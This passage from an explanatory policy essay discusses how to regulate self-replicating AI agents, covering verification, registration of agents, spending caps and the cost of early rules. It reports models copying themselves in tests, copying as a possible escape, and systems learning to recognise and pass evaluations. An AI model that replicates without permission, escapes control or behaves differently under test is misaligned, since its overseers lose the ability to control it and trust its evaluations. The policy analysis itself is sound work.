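Verification may be the hardest part. The campaign points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. A chemical stockpile is heavy and does not move on its own, whereas the model in the Palisade tests would fit on a memory card. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that getting people to verify their compliance with such rules would be "a nightmare". Inspectors would have a better chance with data centres and chip factories, which are few and large.

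### Models that anyone can download

A government can order a company to stop running a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Russell wants every copy of an open-source system to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he says that people can trivially remove the safety training from open-source models, and someone able to do that could probably delete the shutdown code too. He mentions a hardware-based approach, which would be harder to remove but would take years to reach most of the world's computers.

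Any new line would apply mainly to future models. The Beijing scientists propose that developers register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. Some of the models that copied themselves in the Fudan tests had only 14 billion parameters, so they could easily fall below a threshold based on computing power. A threshold based on ability would cover them if somebody ran the right test before release.

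### Useful systems that copy themselves

Businesses would resist a ban that covered ordinary copying. If a company's agents started a million sub-agents a day and a person spent ten seconds approving each one, the company would need about 350 people working eight-hour days. Those people would soon be approving requests without reading them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes deciding in advance which copies to allow. Each new agent would be registered when it is created, and unregistered copying would be forbidden. Registered agents could also have to report any unregistered ones they encountered. This would be practical for a company that wanted to obey, but an agent on a stolen computer would not register. The owners of large computing centres would therefore also have to refuse to run unregistered agents.

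An AI agent's reason for copying itself can be hard to judge, even when the copying is visible. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of an online service to save resources. An agent responsible for keeping that service available could have an ordinary reason to copy itself elsewhere, but the same action might be the start of an escape. A rule based on whether the agent had permission to copy itself would apply in either case, without anyone having to work out what the agent intended.

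The companies that use agents can limit the damage more cheaply. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists caps on the number of agents, computing resources and total spending. A cap on total spending is particularly useful against slow growth, because a hundred small purchases count toward it just as one large purchase does. But the paper places rogue replication at the edge of what these companies can govern. Once an agent has its own money and computers, the company's spending limit no longer affects it.

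### Rules that select for evasion

Enforcement can favour evasive systems, because it removes only the ones that get caught. When Charles Ofria tested programs and deleted those that copied themselves quickly, he ended up with programs that slowed down only during the test. A regulator who withdrew every AI system caught trying to copy itself would be applying much the same rule. The danger is greatest if developers keep adjusting a system until it passes, because they may end up with one that has learned to recognise the test.

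Limits that do not depend on how the system behaves are less vulnerable to this. An agent without the password to a payment account cannot buy computers, however well it performs in an evaluation, although it might still trick somebody into helping. Eiben and colleagues expect that people would have to keep adjusting their controls to stay ahead of evolving robots. A law that took five years to amend would be too slow for this, but regulators could set the aim in law and update the tests every few months.

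### The cost of acting too early

Boudry warns that precaution has downsides of its own, while Müller and colleagues think the possible collapse of society justifies acting now. An inequality can express their disagreement. If a rule costs *C* a year and lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by *d*, and the disaster would cause a loss of *L*, the rule is worthwhile on average if *C* is less than *d* × *L*.

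Suppose the disaster would cost $10 trillion. Lineage records and registration that cost $1 billion a year would be worthwhile if they lowered its yearly probability by more than 0.01 percentage points. A ban on all agents that start other agents might cost $500 billion a year in lost work, so it would have to lower the probability by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who thought the danger remote could therefore support records and registration but reject the ban. These figures are only illustrative. The calculation also becomes unreliable if the loss is irreversible, because nobody can put a firm dollar value on losing control for good, and a large enough value would justify almost any rule.

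Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, who were divided over red lines for automated AI research. One said that red lines could handicap useful development if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Another thought that crossing a threshold that looks alarming today might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, mostly through compulsory reporting and monitoring. The 25 were not a random sample, since the team invited 182 people and looked for those who had worked on the subject.

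Boudry and his opponents disagree less about where to draw a line than about how urgently one is needed. Both sides support the same ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and according to Quillette, both think the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence. A rule about reproduction could apply to a program regardless of how intelligent it is.

Reporting rules would burden companies less than a ban and could show when stricter rules had become necessary. They would have to cover models that companies never release, because outsiders would otherwise have no way of knowing what those models could do. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.
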